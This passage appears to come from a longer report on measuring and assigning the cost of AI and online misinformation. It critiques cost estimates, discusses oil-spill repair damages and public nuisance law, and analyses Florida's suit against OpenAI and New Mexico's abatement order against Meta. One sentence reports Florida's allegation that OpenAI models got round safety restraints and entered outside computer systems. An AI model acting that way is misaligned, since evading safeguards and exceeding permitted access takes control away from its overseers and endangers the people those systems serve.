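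The public health line has no attributable fraction, so it attributes the full cost of the diseases to misinformation, although some adults go unvaccinated because they forget or cannot get an appointment. If misinformation caused a tenth of the cost, the line would shrink to $0.9 billion. The political line takes its 2 percent from a study of how much of the news that Americans read in late 2016 was false, but applies it to campaign spending, which is a different quantity.

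CHEQ's $78 billion total doesn't measure any single quantity. It adds together losses, precautions, a market forecast and the income of people who publish misinformation. Some of these components cover the world, while others cover only the United States. CHEQ calls the total conservative, but nobody could tell from its components whether the true cost is higher or lower.

Some legal scholarship also counts the whole of a problem as harm from misinformation. *The Price of Disinformation* (Henricksen, 2025) includes millions of deaths from tobacco, opioids, lead and sugar among the harms of disinformation. Manufacturers' lies surely contributed to many of these deaths, but some people would have smoked even if the advertising had been honest.

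Other totals are harder to trace. The Cyprus Mail credits the consulting firm McKinsey with an estimate that health misinformation may cost up to $1 trillion a year, but does not cite a report. An assessor should leave out any figure whose calculation is missing.

### Making the polluter pay for repairs

A repair-cost method values harm by the cost of restoring the former condition, without tracing the chain of losses. US law uses this method for oil spills. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, government agencies and Native American tribes act as trustees for the public. They can recover the cost of restoring or replacing damaged natural resources, the value the public loses until the resources recover, and the reasonable cost of assessing the damage. No individual has to prove a loss, and the trustees must spend the money recovered for restoration on that purpose. BP agreed to pay $8.8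 billion in natural resource damages of this kind after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

Trustees can often express the interim loss in acres instead of dollars. Suppose a spill ruins 100 acres of marsh for ten years, a loss of 1,000 acre-years. A new 20-acre marsh that lasts 50 years would supply 1,000 acre-years, so the polluter pays to clean the old marsh and to build the new one. (In practice the new marsh would have to be larger, because trustees discount benefits that arrive later.)

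Repairing a harm can cost far more than the money anyone would lose from it. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a US appeals court struck down a rule, issued under a related pollution statute, that limited damages to the repair cost or the lost value of using the resource, whichever was less. The court observed that under such a rule, a polluter that killed a seal might owe only the market price of its pelt, about $15. But the court left room for exceptions where repair is impossible or its cost is grossly disproportionate.

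No US statute appoints a trustee for the information environment, but an abatement fund, like the one in the New Mexico case, also pays for repair. A trustee would need to list the repair work and estimate its cost, and only some of the obvious kinds of work would restore anything.

Corrections work best when they reach the people who were misled. Suppose an assistant gave 300,000 patients a wrong answer about a medicine, and the developer uses its logs to send each of them a correction. If half read it and half of those readers change their minds, the message corrects 75,000 false beliefs and leaves 225,000. Public corrections are less precise. *Real-Time Verification Is the Only Way to Stop Viral Lies* (Levine, 2026) reports a warning from Meta's Oversight Board that crowdsourced correction programmes often fail to curb misinformation. The Council of Canadian Academies notes that a falsehood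 is harder to correct when it offers a simple causal explanation, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism.

Verification, such as a fact-checking service or a tool that confirms where a photograph came from, prevents future harm but does not repair past harm. It is like supplying bottled water while a river is dirty. A trustee could reasonably charge the responsible party for it until the repairs are complete, but a permanent service would be a new public benefit.

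Support for reference works counts as restoration if it replaces something that AI output damaged or drove away. A trustee could pay experts to repair encyclopedia entries that contain invented sources, or to answer the kinds of programming questions that volunteers on Stack Overflow no longer answer. Paying Wikimedia for the cost of AI crawler traffic would reimburse an expense but would not add or correct any information.

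Grants to local news mostly fund a substitute for the lost reporting, because a reporter hired in 2027 can't cover a council meeting that nobody attended in 2025. Local papers were losing readers and advertisers long before chatbots, so a developer should pay only for the part of the decline that AI caused. To calculate that part, the trustee would need an estimate of how much local reporting there would have been without AI.

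Cleaning archives comes closest to removing oil from a beach, since it takes false material out of the sources people use, but copies survive. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a paper on soy labels and taste by the food researcher Brian Wansink, which a journal retracted in April 2017. Of the paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction. When McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on the subject, it recommended the paper and did not mention the retraction. A human wrote that paper, but AI-written falsehoods can survive in the same way, so a budget for cleaning archives should cover search indexes and AI models as well as the original pages.

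### A price for each Community Notes rating

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies that auction advertising space check some advertisements afterwards and fine the advertisers in proportion to the harm each one causes. Advertisers who expect large fines would then bid less or not at all.

Parker and colleagues estimate the benefit using Community Notes, a system in which users of the social network X attach notes to posts and rate each other's notes. A post loses one point for each user who writes a note calling it misleading, one for each "helpful" rating that note receives and half a point for each "somewhat helpful" rating. Notes in the post's defence count in its favour. A post with a single critical note that drew 600 "helpful" and 200 "somewhat helpful" ratings would score −701. Parker and colleagues divide the score by the post's age in months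 and multiply the result by a scaling parameter, ζ, in dollars per point.

Community Notes doesn't assign a dollar value to a point, so Parker and colleagues borrowed values from research on advertising. One study estimated the cost of annoying advertisements at $1.53 per thousand views, and another estimated the cost of an interaction with a targeted advertisement at $0.54. Parker and colleagues used the average scores in their data to convert these figures to $2.71 and $2.54 per point. The first calculation in effect assumes that the average post does as much harm per view as an annoying advertisement. Community Notes then determines how the harm is divided among posts, but not the total.

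The simulation uses several values of ζ. The gain is the improvement in total welfare, which is the advertiser's benefit minus the harm to others.

| Dollars per point (ζ) | Average harm per post per month | Gain per ad if all bidders risk a fine | Gain per ad if only winners do | Gain per month for 89,000 ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | $560 | $20 | $52 | $1.8 million to $4.6 million |
| $10 | $2,000 | $430 | $621 | $38 million to $55 million |

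Multiplying the parameter by 3.6 multiplies the gain per advertisement by between 12 and 22, because the parameter determines both which advertisements ought to lose and how much each loss saves. Suppose two advertisers compete for one space. The first would pay $100 and has a harm score of 10 points a month, while the second would pay $60 and does no harm. If harm is valued at $2.80 a point, the first advertisement is worth $100 − $28 = $72 to society, so it should win anyway and the fines make no difference. At $10 a point, it is worth nothing, and giving the space to the second advertiser produces a gain of $60.

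Parker and colleagues justify the $10 by supposing that a post harms the rest of society about twice as much as it harms the platform's users, but they have no measurement of that ratio. Their number of advertisements comes from Facebook in 2018, while their scores come from heavily rated posts on X, which had a median of about five million views and many of which were not advertisements. Parker and colleagues call their estimate of $1 million to $10 million a month illustrative and warn against using it as a forecast. The idea of fining advertisers for harm does not depend on that estimate, but a regulator would need a defensible value for ζ before setting any fines.

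### Adding up without counting twice

Suppose an assessor has three figures for the same wave of false medical answers. Treating the people who fell ill before the errors could be corrected cost $40 million, correcting the record will cost $60 million, and, according to a survey, households would have paid $90 million to avoid the whole episode. The assessor can report either the $90 million from the survey or the $100 million in interim losses and repair costs, but should not add them to get $190 million, because the amount households would pay already reflects the illness and confusion the episode caused. Similarly, when a patient loses $1,000 in wages and so pays $200 less in tax, society loses $1,000, not $1,200, because the $200 would have come out of those wages.

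Whether to subtract benefits from the losses, such as the illnesses that an assistant's correct answers prevented, depends on what the estimate is for, as does the choice of baseline. Benefits should be subtracted when estimating the assistant's net effect on society, but not when charging the developer for errors it could have fixed cheaply without losing correct answers.

The result should be a range that reflects the least certain link. The State of Hawaii's *False Information and Rumors* repeats an estimate that pandemic misinformation cost the United States between $50 million and $300 million a day, a sixfold range that shows how little is known. If the hoax belief was decisive for between a quarter and all of the Canadians who held it, the hospital costs were roughly C$75 million to C$299 million. Better evidence about why people refused the vaccine could narrow that range a great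 deal, whereas better hospital records would barely change it.

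## What a public nuisance claim must prove

An estimate of the harm is of little use unless someone has the right to collect money for it. The information environment has no trustee with that right, but public officials might be able to use public nuisance law instead. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, and officials can sue to stop it and to make those responsible pay for repairs.

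### Who may sue

The public nuisance claim began in medieval England, where the Crown used it to clear obstructions from public roads and waterways, as Kendrick recounts in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023). A log across a road might delay each traveller by ten minutes. No traveller would sue over that, so the Crown acted for all of them. The list of public nuisances grew over time to include selling unsound meat, keeping a tiger in a pen beside the highway and being a common scold (someone who constantly quarrelled with the neighbours). American officials later used the claim against river sewage, brothels and, in the 1890s, a railway strike. In the late 1990s, lawsuits that used it led the tobacco industry to settle with all 50 states for $246 billion.

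An attorney general who brings a public nuisance claim represents everyone in the state, so the state doesn't have to find a reader who lost more than 40 cents. The size of each loss also doesn't matter, because a court can order the defendant to pay for abatement instead of dividing a sum among 50 million people. The attorney general still faces the problem of proving causation.

A private person can bring the claim only after suffering a special injury, meaning harm different in kind from what the rest of the public suffered. The English judge Anthony Fitzherbert gave the classic example in 1535: a rider who falls at night into a ditch dug across the highway can sue, though other travellers only have to go round it. In *Burgess v. M/V Tamano* (1973), a federal court in Maine let commercial fishermen and clam diggers sue over an oil spill because it had cost them their livelihood, but dismissed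 the claims of beachfront businesses that had lost customers.

An ordinary reader who wastes a minute checking a chatbot's answer has no special injury. The French magazine Le Point might have one, since Meta AI attributed to it a story it never published. But a suit by Le Point would concern its own reputation, and an official would still have to sue over most of the diffuse harm. That gives officials a lot of discretion, and an attorney general could pursue only the errors that embarrass one political party.

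### Is reliable information a public right?

The modern definition of public nuisance comes from section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1979 summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts can depart from this definition, but many start with it. A claim about AI misinformation is most likely to fail on the first element, the public right.

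The Restatement's commentary illustrates the idea with a polluted stream. Pollution is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives a hundred riverside owners of water they use on their land, since each owner has lost something of their own. If the pollution kills the fish in a navigable stream, it is a public nuisance because the whole community loses its right to fish there. The number of victims does not determine whether a nuisance is public. The commentary also says that the right not to be defrauded or defamed belongs to individuals, even though everyone has it.

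A public nuisance claim must show interference with a right shared by the general public, which is difficult for anyone suing over false answers from a chatbot. A patient who stops taking a medicine because of a chatbot's mistake has suffered a personal injury. A million such injuries may not amount to interference with a public right, just as polluting a stream is not a public nuisance merely because many riverside owners lose the use of its water.

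Courts have disagreed about what counts as a public right. In *State v. Lead Industries Association* (2008), Rhode Island's Supreme Court overturned a jury verdict against three makers of lead paint. It held that public rights concern resources that the public shares, such as air, water and rights of way, and that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is not a public right, however many children the paint harms. In a 2004 case that Chicago brought against gun makers, the Illinois Supreme Court was similarly reluctant to recognise a public right to be free from the risk that other people will misuse a legal product. But in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three paint companies, treating housing as a resource on which the whole community depends. A plaintiff could try to argue that information is such a resource too.

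One test of whether a harm is public is whether it can be repaired for one person without being repaired for everyone. By this test, losing clean water is a private harm, because a tanker can supply one landowner while the neighbours go without, but losing a river's fish is a public one, because nobody can restock the river for a single angler. A false belief is also a private harm, since a correction can reach one patient and miss the next. Retraining the model would help all patients at once, but that doesn't make the harm public. Redesigning a defective car would also help everyone at risk, and courts still treat injuries from car crashes as private.

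Damage to shared sources is more plausibly a public harm. Removing invented citations from an encyclopedia or a search index repairs it for every reader, so the harm is indivisible. The loss of original reporting is equally indivisible, but it is harder to call a violation of anyone's rights, because no newspaper has a duty to investigate a medicine and companies routinely take readers from each other.

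Even in a claim over contaminated sources, a plaintiff would have to show that the public has a right to uncontaminated ones. The public has had a right to fish in navigable waters for centuries, but no American court appears to have recognised a comparable right to accurate reference works, and people are free to publish inaccurate ones.

An attorney general would therefore do better to rely on a right that courts already recognize, and to treat misinformation as the means of interfering with it. Public health is the obvious choice, and vaccine misinformation is probably the best example, because an unvaccinated person can infect strangers who never saw the false claim. Elections are another possibility. An assistant that gives thousands of voters the wrong polling date does something close to blocking the road to the polling station. Either claim would cover much less than the whole information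 environment, but a court could decide it without inventing a new right.

### When wrong answers become unreasonable

Under section 821B, a court can find an interference unreasonable if it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience. The court can also do so if a law prohibits the conduct, or if the effect is continuing or long-lasting and the defendant knows or has reason to know that it is significant.

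Whether an effect is significant depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, the assistant led to 2,400 more harmful cases a day than a slightly more accurate search engine would have, and a jury might think that significant. If the search engine had been less accurate than the assistant, the developer could argue that the assistant had reduced the interference.

Laws seldom prohibit giving a wrong answer. Laws against deceptive advertising are more useful to the plaintiff, because a company may break them by promoting its chatbot as reliable while knowing that it often errs. But the unlawful conduct would then be the advertising, so the plaintiff would have to connect the harm to people's reliance on that advertising.

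Knowledge should be easier to prove. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and developers have published many tests showing that chatbots make mistakes, and a false claim can persist in archives long after someone corrects the model. General knowledge that a model errs may not be enough, since no developer can remove every error. The best evidence would be that the company knew about a particular kind of error and could have fixed it cheaply. A developer that declined to spend $5 million to prevent $20 million of harm would find it hard to argue that its conduct was reasonable.

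### Tracing the harm and controlling its source

An official suing on behalf of the public does not need to show which patients stopped taking a medicine because of an AI answer. The official could instead try to prove the total harm with an attributable fraction.

Courts also ask whether the link between conduct and harm is direct enough. In *City of Cleveland v. Ameriquest* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected the city's public nuisance claim against companies that had financed risky mortgages. Cleveland blamed them for the abandoned houses, fires and crime that followed a wave of foreclosures. The court held that too many independent decisions separated the financing from these harms, including decisions by looters, drug dealers and homeowners who neglected their property.

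The number of decisions between an AI model's output and an injury varies. If a patient reads a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer and takes it, the only intervening decision is the patient's own. If a marketing firm uses the model to write an article, a website publishes it, a search engine ranks it and the patient finds the dose that way, the developer has a defence similar to Ameriquest's. A plaintiff would be wise to concentrate on answers that people receive directly from the model.

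Some states also require that the defendant controlled the source of the nuisance when the damage occurred. Rhode Island's court rejected the lead paint case partly because the manufacturers had lost control of the paint when they sold it. California courts instead consider whether the defendant created the nuisance or helped to create it.

Control is a rare point on which the comparison with older products favours the plaintiff. A paint company cannot change the paint already on a house's walls, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers produces each answer itself and can alter or withdraw the model at any time. Microsoft showed this when Bing stopped producing summaries for the queries that NPR had reported. A developer has much less control over a model it releases for anyone to download, or over an answer that a user has already copied to a website.

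### Objections to suing over products

Kendrick, a law professor at the University of Virginia, sorts critics of modern public nuisance suits into three groups. One group, the traditionalists, argues that the claim is meant for blocked roads and noxious uses of land, and that recent suits over tobacco, guns and opioids have little to do with its history. Kendrick replies that public nuisance has long dealt with harmful products, and old cases about unsound meat support this.

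That history is less help in a case about information, because a false answer usually does harm only if someone believes it, whereas bad meat makes people ill whatever they think of it. The common scold is a precedent for treating words as a nuisance, but the offence was disturbing the neighbourhood, whether or not the scold's complaints were accurate.

Formalists doubt that public nuisance is a tort. In an ordinary tort case, one person wrongs another, who sues for compensation. Public nuisance has roots in criminal law, officials enforce it, and the usual remedy is to end a harmful condition. Thomas Merrill, one of the sceptics Kendrick cites, raised the doubt in the title of his 2011 article, *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?* If public nuisance isn't a tort, judges have less reason to extend it to new subjects by analogy with negligence or defective products, and should perhaps wait for legislators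 to do so.

Kendrick answers that tort law has long imposed duties on people who create risks for others, and that public nuisance applies the same principle when the risk falls on the public. This persuasively explains why a company might owe the public a duty. But the claim still requires a public right, and a developer could accept Kendrick's whole argument about risk and still win on that element.

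Business groups object on more practical grounds that public nuisance lets plaintiffs escape the limits of product liability law. Someone who sues over a defective product must generally prove the defect, connect the product to a particular injury and bring the case before a deadline. A state suing over a nuisance may not have to do any of this. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on civil lawsuits, calls the result a "super tort". In 1993 a federal appeals court hearing a North Dakota school district's nuisance claim over asbestos feared that nuisance would become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, which undid a judgment of about $650 million against pharmacy chains that had sold opioids.

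The complaint is strongest where product liability would have worked. If a chatbot tells a patient to take a lethal dose, the family can sue, and a state should not be able to bring the same case without proving the hard parts. But product liability law offers nothing to 50 million people who have each lost 40 cents, so in that case a nuisance claim would not replace a better remedy.

AI companies also have trouble making this objection consistently. In October 2026, while defending private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If that is right, a nuisance claim about ChatGPT cannot really be a product claim. Defendants may argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, but a judge would notice the inconsistency.

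The last group of critics Kendrick discusses, the institutionalists, object that attorneys general use these suits to make policy that legislators should make. Kendrick concedes the danger but defends public nuisance as a response to regulators who have failed to do their job. It is debatable whether that defence covers AI misinformation. A legislature that has not set an accuracy standard for chatbots may have neglected the problem, or it may have decided against a standard because of the difficulties of writing one.

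### How two courts treated the opioid crisis

More than 3,000 lawsuits over the opioid crisis have included public nuisance claims. Governments alleged that companies had endangered public health by marketing or distributing addictive painkillers. These cases are the best indication of how judges might treat a new kind of product.

Oklahoma's opioid case against Johnson & Johnson was the first to go to trial. In 2019 the judge ordered the company to pay $572 million towards abatement, then reduced the amount to $465 million to correct a calculation error. The state had wanted 20 times as much. In November 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court decided that the company owed nothing. It held that selling products rarely violates a public right, that manufacturers do not usually control a product after selling it, and that a nuisance theory could make them liable forever.

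By then Oklahoma had settled identical claims with Purdue Pharma for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. The state collected $355 million in all on a legal theory that its highest court later rejected. Such settlements help explain why officials keep bringing these cases even though, as Kendrick notes, their record in court is mixed at best.

In October 2025, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit revived a public nuisance case that the city of Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, had brought against three drug distributors. The city and county had asked for about $2.5 billion to pay for treatment and prevention over 15 years. The trial judge had ruled that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the distribution of opioids, and that the money would compensate for the effects of addiction rather than abate a nuisance. The appeals court disagreed on both points. It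 accepted that a defendant can abate a nuisance by paying to repair its effects, which matters for misinformation because stopping an AI system from repeating a false answer does nothing for people who already believe it.

The West Virginia decision is a less secure precedent than it may look. West Virginia's highest court had declined to say whether the state's nuisance law covered opioids, so the federal judges had to predict what it would decide, and it may yet decide otherwise. Federal law also required the distributors to guard against their drugs being diverted to illegal use, while no comparable federal statute requires AI developers to make their models' answers accurate.

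Oklahoma's reasoning about control does not apply well to a chatbot that the developer runs itself. A court that followed Oklahoma would probably still reject a claim based on wrong answers, because the reasoning about public rights does apply.

### What Florida alleges against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, the last for public nuisance. Most of the complaint concerns suicide, violence, addiction and harm to children, but six paragraphs allege that ChatGPT is unreliable.

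Those paragraphs rely partly on the EBU and BBC study of news answers, which Florida credits to the BBC and NPR. Florida alleges that about 45 percent of questions to chatbots about world events "produce errors and misrepresent news content". That overstates the result, because the figure counts poor sourcing as well as errors and covers three assistants besides ChatGPT. Florida also quotes several bizarre statements from a collection of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, including a claim that school shootings serve the "deep state", but does not say how common such answers were.

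The state's most useful allegation for a nuisance claim concerns the courts. Lawyers have filed documents citing cases that ChatGPT invented, and judges have imposed fines of $10,000 in California, $5,000 in New York and $1,000 in Florida. A Florida appeals judge reported that the number of filings with AI misuse was still rising. Fake precedents take up the time of the courts, a public institution everyone relies on, so they come closer to a public harm than the state's example of bad tax advice. OpenAI would answer that the lawyers had a professional duty to check the citations.

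Elsewhere the state cites a medical study in which people who used AI, including ChatGPT, got the wrong diagnosis as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves. This finding contradicts advertising that presents ChatGPT as a capable health adviser, but it is weak evidence of harm, because if the error rates were the same, the chatbot added no wrong diagnoses.

The table shows where unreliable answers appear in the counts themselves.

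| Count | Claim | Specific reference to unreliable or false answers |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices | One of ten practices listed as unfair |
| II | Unconscionable practices | One of ten listed practices |
| III | Deceptive practices | Two of five listed deceptions |
| IV | Collecting children's data | None |
| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | None |
| VII and VIII | Defective design and failure to warn | None |
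| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | None (it concerns safety for teenagers) |
| X | Public nuisance | None, except by reference to the other counts |

Very little of the nuisance count rests on misinformation. In it, the state names health, safety and peace as the public rights at issue, and lists the dangers as self-harm, violence, eating disorders, AI addiction and cognitive decline, plus a catch-all for other topics known to cause harm. The count includes unreliable answers only because the state repeats its earlier allegations by reference and bases the nuisance on the conduct described in the first nine counts. In a press release about the suit, the Florida Attorney General likewise mentioned "dangerous errors" only after self-harm, violence, data collection and addiction.

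This is probably sound strategy, since public health is a familiar public right and a suicide is easier to explain to a jury than a small decline in an encyclopedia's quality. The claim still faces the usual objections. Florida pleads in two other counts that ChatGPT is a product, so OpenAI can argue that the nuisance count evades product liability law. One of the statutes the state relies on allows suits against the owner of the building or ground where a nuisance exists, wording that favors a traditionalist reading. In 2001, a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, calling it an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. The state also asks for money to abate the nuisance but doesn't name a sum or describe the work the money would fund.

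No court has yet decided whether the nuisance claim is valid, because the first dispute was over where to hear the case. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because the state had cited a federal statute on children's privacy. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), Florida replied on 10 July that all its claims arose under state law. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the federal judge sent the case back in September after finding that the court had no jurisdiction.

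On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The state's main evidence is a series of incidents in which OpenAI's models got round safety restraints or entered outside computer systems, together with the alleged risks to children (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI responded that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling.

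OpenAI may also raise defences based on free speech and the immunity of online platforms, as Meta did against New Mexico's nuisance claim. If Florida overcomes all of these defences and wins on the nuisance count, the court could base its decision entirely on self-harm and violence, without deciding whether giving millions of people unreliable answers violates a public right.

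## How a New Mexico court priced a diffuse online harm

No court has ruled on Florida's nuisance claim against OpenAI, but a New Mexico court has ruled on a public nuisance claim against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. On 6 August 2026, in *State ex rel. Torrez v. Meta*, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay $567 million into an abatement fund. The harm was to teenagers' mental health and safety, not misinformation. But Biedscheid had to decide what one company should pay for a harm that had many causes and was spread across a population, and someone assessing AI misinformation faces the same problem.

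A separate New Mexico case against Meta did involve misinformation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in October another judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The sum was based on a count of consumer protection violations, at up to $5,000 each, so it does not measure harm to the public.

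### Meta's polluting factory

Biedscheid split the case in two. A jury first imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading young users about the risks of its platforms, and Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury.

Meta asked the judge to imagine a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. A court could order the owner to stop the emissions and remedy the existing harm. It could not close the factory, obstruct production or make the owner treat illnesses that the smoke had not caused. The harm also had to interfere with a public right.

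In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Biedscheid accepted the analogy and its limits but still ruled against Meta. In this analogy, the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children were the pollution. Because the judge separated the product from the pollution, he could address the harm without banning any posts. Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. Biedscheid rejected Meta's defence under that statute because the state was challenging the platforms' design.

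### Burdens on schools, hospitals and police

According to Source New Mexico's *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*, Meta argued that bullying, sexual extortion and depression are individual harms. Biedscheid responded by looking at the institutions that deal with the consequences. An education official testified that every school superintendent in the state had reported problems with social media. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for psychiatric beds. A police commander said that officers needed a warrant to open about three-quarters of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation because nobody at Meta had looked at them first.

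This reasoning could turn almost any common injury into a public nuisance. Car crashes also fill emergency rooms. Children with lead poisoning also need extra help at school, yet Rhode Island's Supreme Court found no public right at stake in the state's lead paint case. A higher court could reverse Biedscheid on this point.

The judge's second ground does not depend on public institutions. New Mexico's nuisance statute also covers conduct that injures "public health, safety, morals or welfare". In *State ex rel. Marron v. Compere* (1940), the state's Supreme Court held that an unskilled person who practised medicine day after day could be a public nuisance, because this endangered a whole community's health. Biedscheid concluded that Meta's methods for keeping teenagers on its platforms endangered the community in a similar way.

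### The 21 percent estimate

The state's main statistical witness was Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science and health science. Ward analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusted for the confounding factors that the survey recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21 percent of those with any mental health concern, which implies that nearly half of the age group had one.

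The 21 percent is an attributable fraction, and Ward calculated others for particular problems. They ranged from 15 percent for sleeping less than eight hours to 40 percent for disordered eating among middle-school students. The figure for symptoms of depression was 26 percent.

It is hard to tell how Ward reached these numbers, because Biedscheid did not set out the relative risks. According to the judgment, high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 percent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. If half of all students were heavy users, that difference would give an attributable fraction of about 15 percent. The fraction would reach 26 percent only if nearly every student were a heavy user. Ward must have also counted the effects of lighter use, or relied on larger effects from other research.

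Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. Judge Biedscheid found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete and the other three too restrictive about what counted as evidence. The judge preferred the state's witnesses because they considered the evidence as a whole, including studies that followed teenagers over time, experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less depressed, and reports from clinicians.

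Judge Biedscheid was right that a civil court need not wait for definitive proof, but also remarked that Meta's three experts did not regularly treat patients, which is a poor reason to discount their reading of the studies. A psychiatrist who sees that a depressed teenager uses Instagram constantly still cannot tell how that teenager would have felt without it. Ward's adjustments are also limited to factors the survey covered. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online, and one year's survey cannot show which came first. The experiments help with that problem, but they do not make the 21 percent precise.

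The state did not need a precise figure to win. Biedscheid wrote that even without the percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were a highly probable result of Meta's practices. The judge also required only that Meta be a substantial factor, meaning a significant contributor to the harm even if there were other causes. That standard mattered because Ward's 21 percent covers all social media. The state's own representative had named Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit and Discord as contributors, and had called Snapchat the main platform for sexual extortion. Biedscheid followed the California court in the *ConAgra* paint case and held that other companies' contributions did not excuse Meta.

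Meta also pointed to other causes of poor mental health among New Mexico's teenagers. Biedscheid replied that, under a rule of injury law, someone who injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the whole injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered less.

### From $3.7 billion to $567 million

New Mexico's nuisance statute provides for abatement and does not mention damages, so Judge Biedscheid priced the work of abating the nuisance, not a teenager's depression or lost sleep. Neither the judge nor the parties could find an earlier abatement fund in New Mexico, and the judge relied on *ConAgra* and the Fourth Circuit's opioid decision. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likens the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up.

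The calculation began with a 15-year plan by Dana Weiner, an expert in child welfare policy, and an economist's cost estimates. The plan would cost about $3.7 billion. In May 2026 the state wanted Meta to pay all of it (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). By June the state was asking for $953 million, about 26 percent of the total, as Meta's "equitable share", Source New Mexico reports.

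Judge Biedscheid reduced the state's costs in three ways. The judge cut the period from 15 years to five because a longer plan would treat harms that do not exist yet, and refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics. The judge then reduced the costs to reflect Meta's market share because other companies were partly responsible, although Meta had not proposed any division of responsibility.

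| Category | Amount |
|---|---|
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Referral, linkage and coordination | $15 million |
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Implementation, quality improvement and evaluation | $9 million |
| Total | $567 million |

Readers can't recompute these amounts from the judgment because Biedscheid did not state the starting total, the percentage he used for Meta's market share or the figure for the excluded buildings. Meta's percentage could fall anywhere in a wide range, depending on how quickly the state's plan would have spent its money.

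| Share of the $3.7 billion due in the first five years | Cost of those years | Market share that would give $567 million |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | $1.23 billion | 46 percent |
| One-half | $1.85 billion | 31 percent |
| 60 percent | $2.22 billion | 26 percent |

Taking out the cost of new buildings would raise all three market shares.

Biedscheid did not explain what "market share" measures either. A survey in evidence found that 50 percent of US teenagers used Instagram every day and 20 percent used Facebook, compared with 73 percent for YouTube and 57 percent for TikTok. Adding these percentages gives Meta 35 percent of daily use among the four apps. But Biedscheid wrote that Instagram and Facebook stand out for their emphasis on personal relationships. If we leave out YouTube because it is mainly a place to watch videos, Meta's share rises to 55 percent. Of the $1.23 billion in five-year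 costs, Meta would owe about $430 million under the first definition and $680 million under the second.

Because of these gaps, an appeals court cannot check the arithmetic, and TikTok cannot predict what it would owe if New Mexico sued it next. A judge in an AI case could follow Biedscheid's steps in the same order but would have to find another way to calculate the share.

Biedscheid accepted that Meta's platforms help people keep in touch, support isolated groups and bring customers to small businesses. The judge treated these benefits as a reason not to order changes that would make the platforms unworkable, but did not reduce the fund to account for them.

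### What the judge left to legislators

The state had asked for much more than money. Biedscheid ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and hide "like" counts from them by default. Meta must also display information about risks and safety tools on the platforms. Meta had proposed many of these measures.

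Judge Biedscheid refused to order strict age checks, although the judgment calls age verification the key to making the platforms safe. A federal children's privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13. Phone companies and app stores could help verify ages, but they were not parties to the case. The judge also expected that strict checks on Meta alone would send teenagers to its competitors, and noted that parliaments had made the rules in Britain, the European Union and Australia.

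For similar reasons, Biedscheid did not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay, despite finding that they make the platforms hard to stop using. Competitors use the same features, and restricting these features might conflict with free-speech law and Section 230 because they affect how users see content. On the same legal grounds, the judge refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, and called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational".

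The state also wanted an independent monitor. Biedscheid returned to the factory comparison and pointed out that a monitor normally measures known pollutants against a set limit. The state's monitor would have decided both what to measure and what the limits should be.

The New Mexico Department of Justice has taken some of these requests to the legislature. In a briefing for legislators, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the department recommends overhauling consumer protection law and passing a law that requires age verification.

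### The appeal and the money

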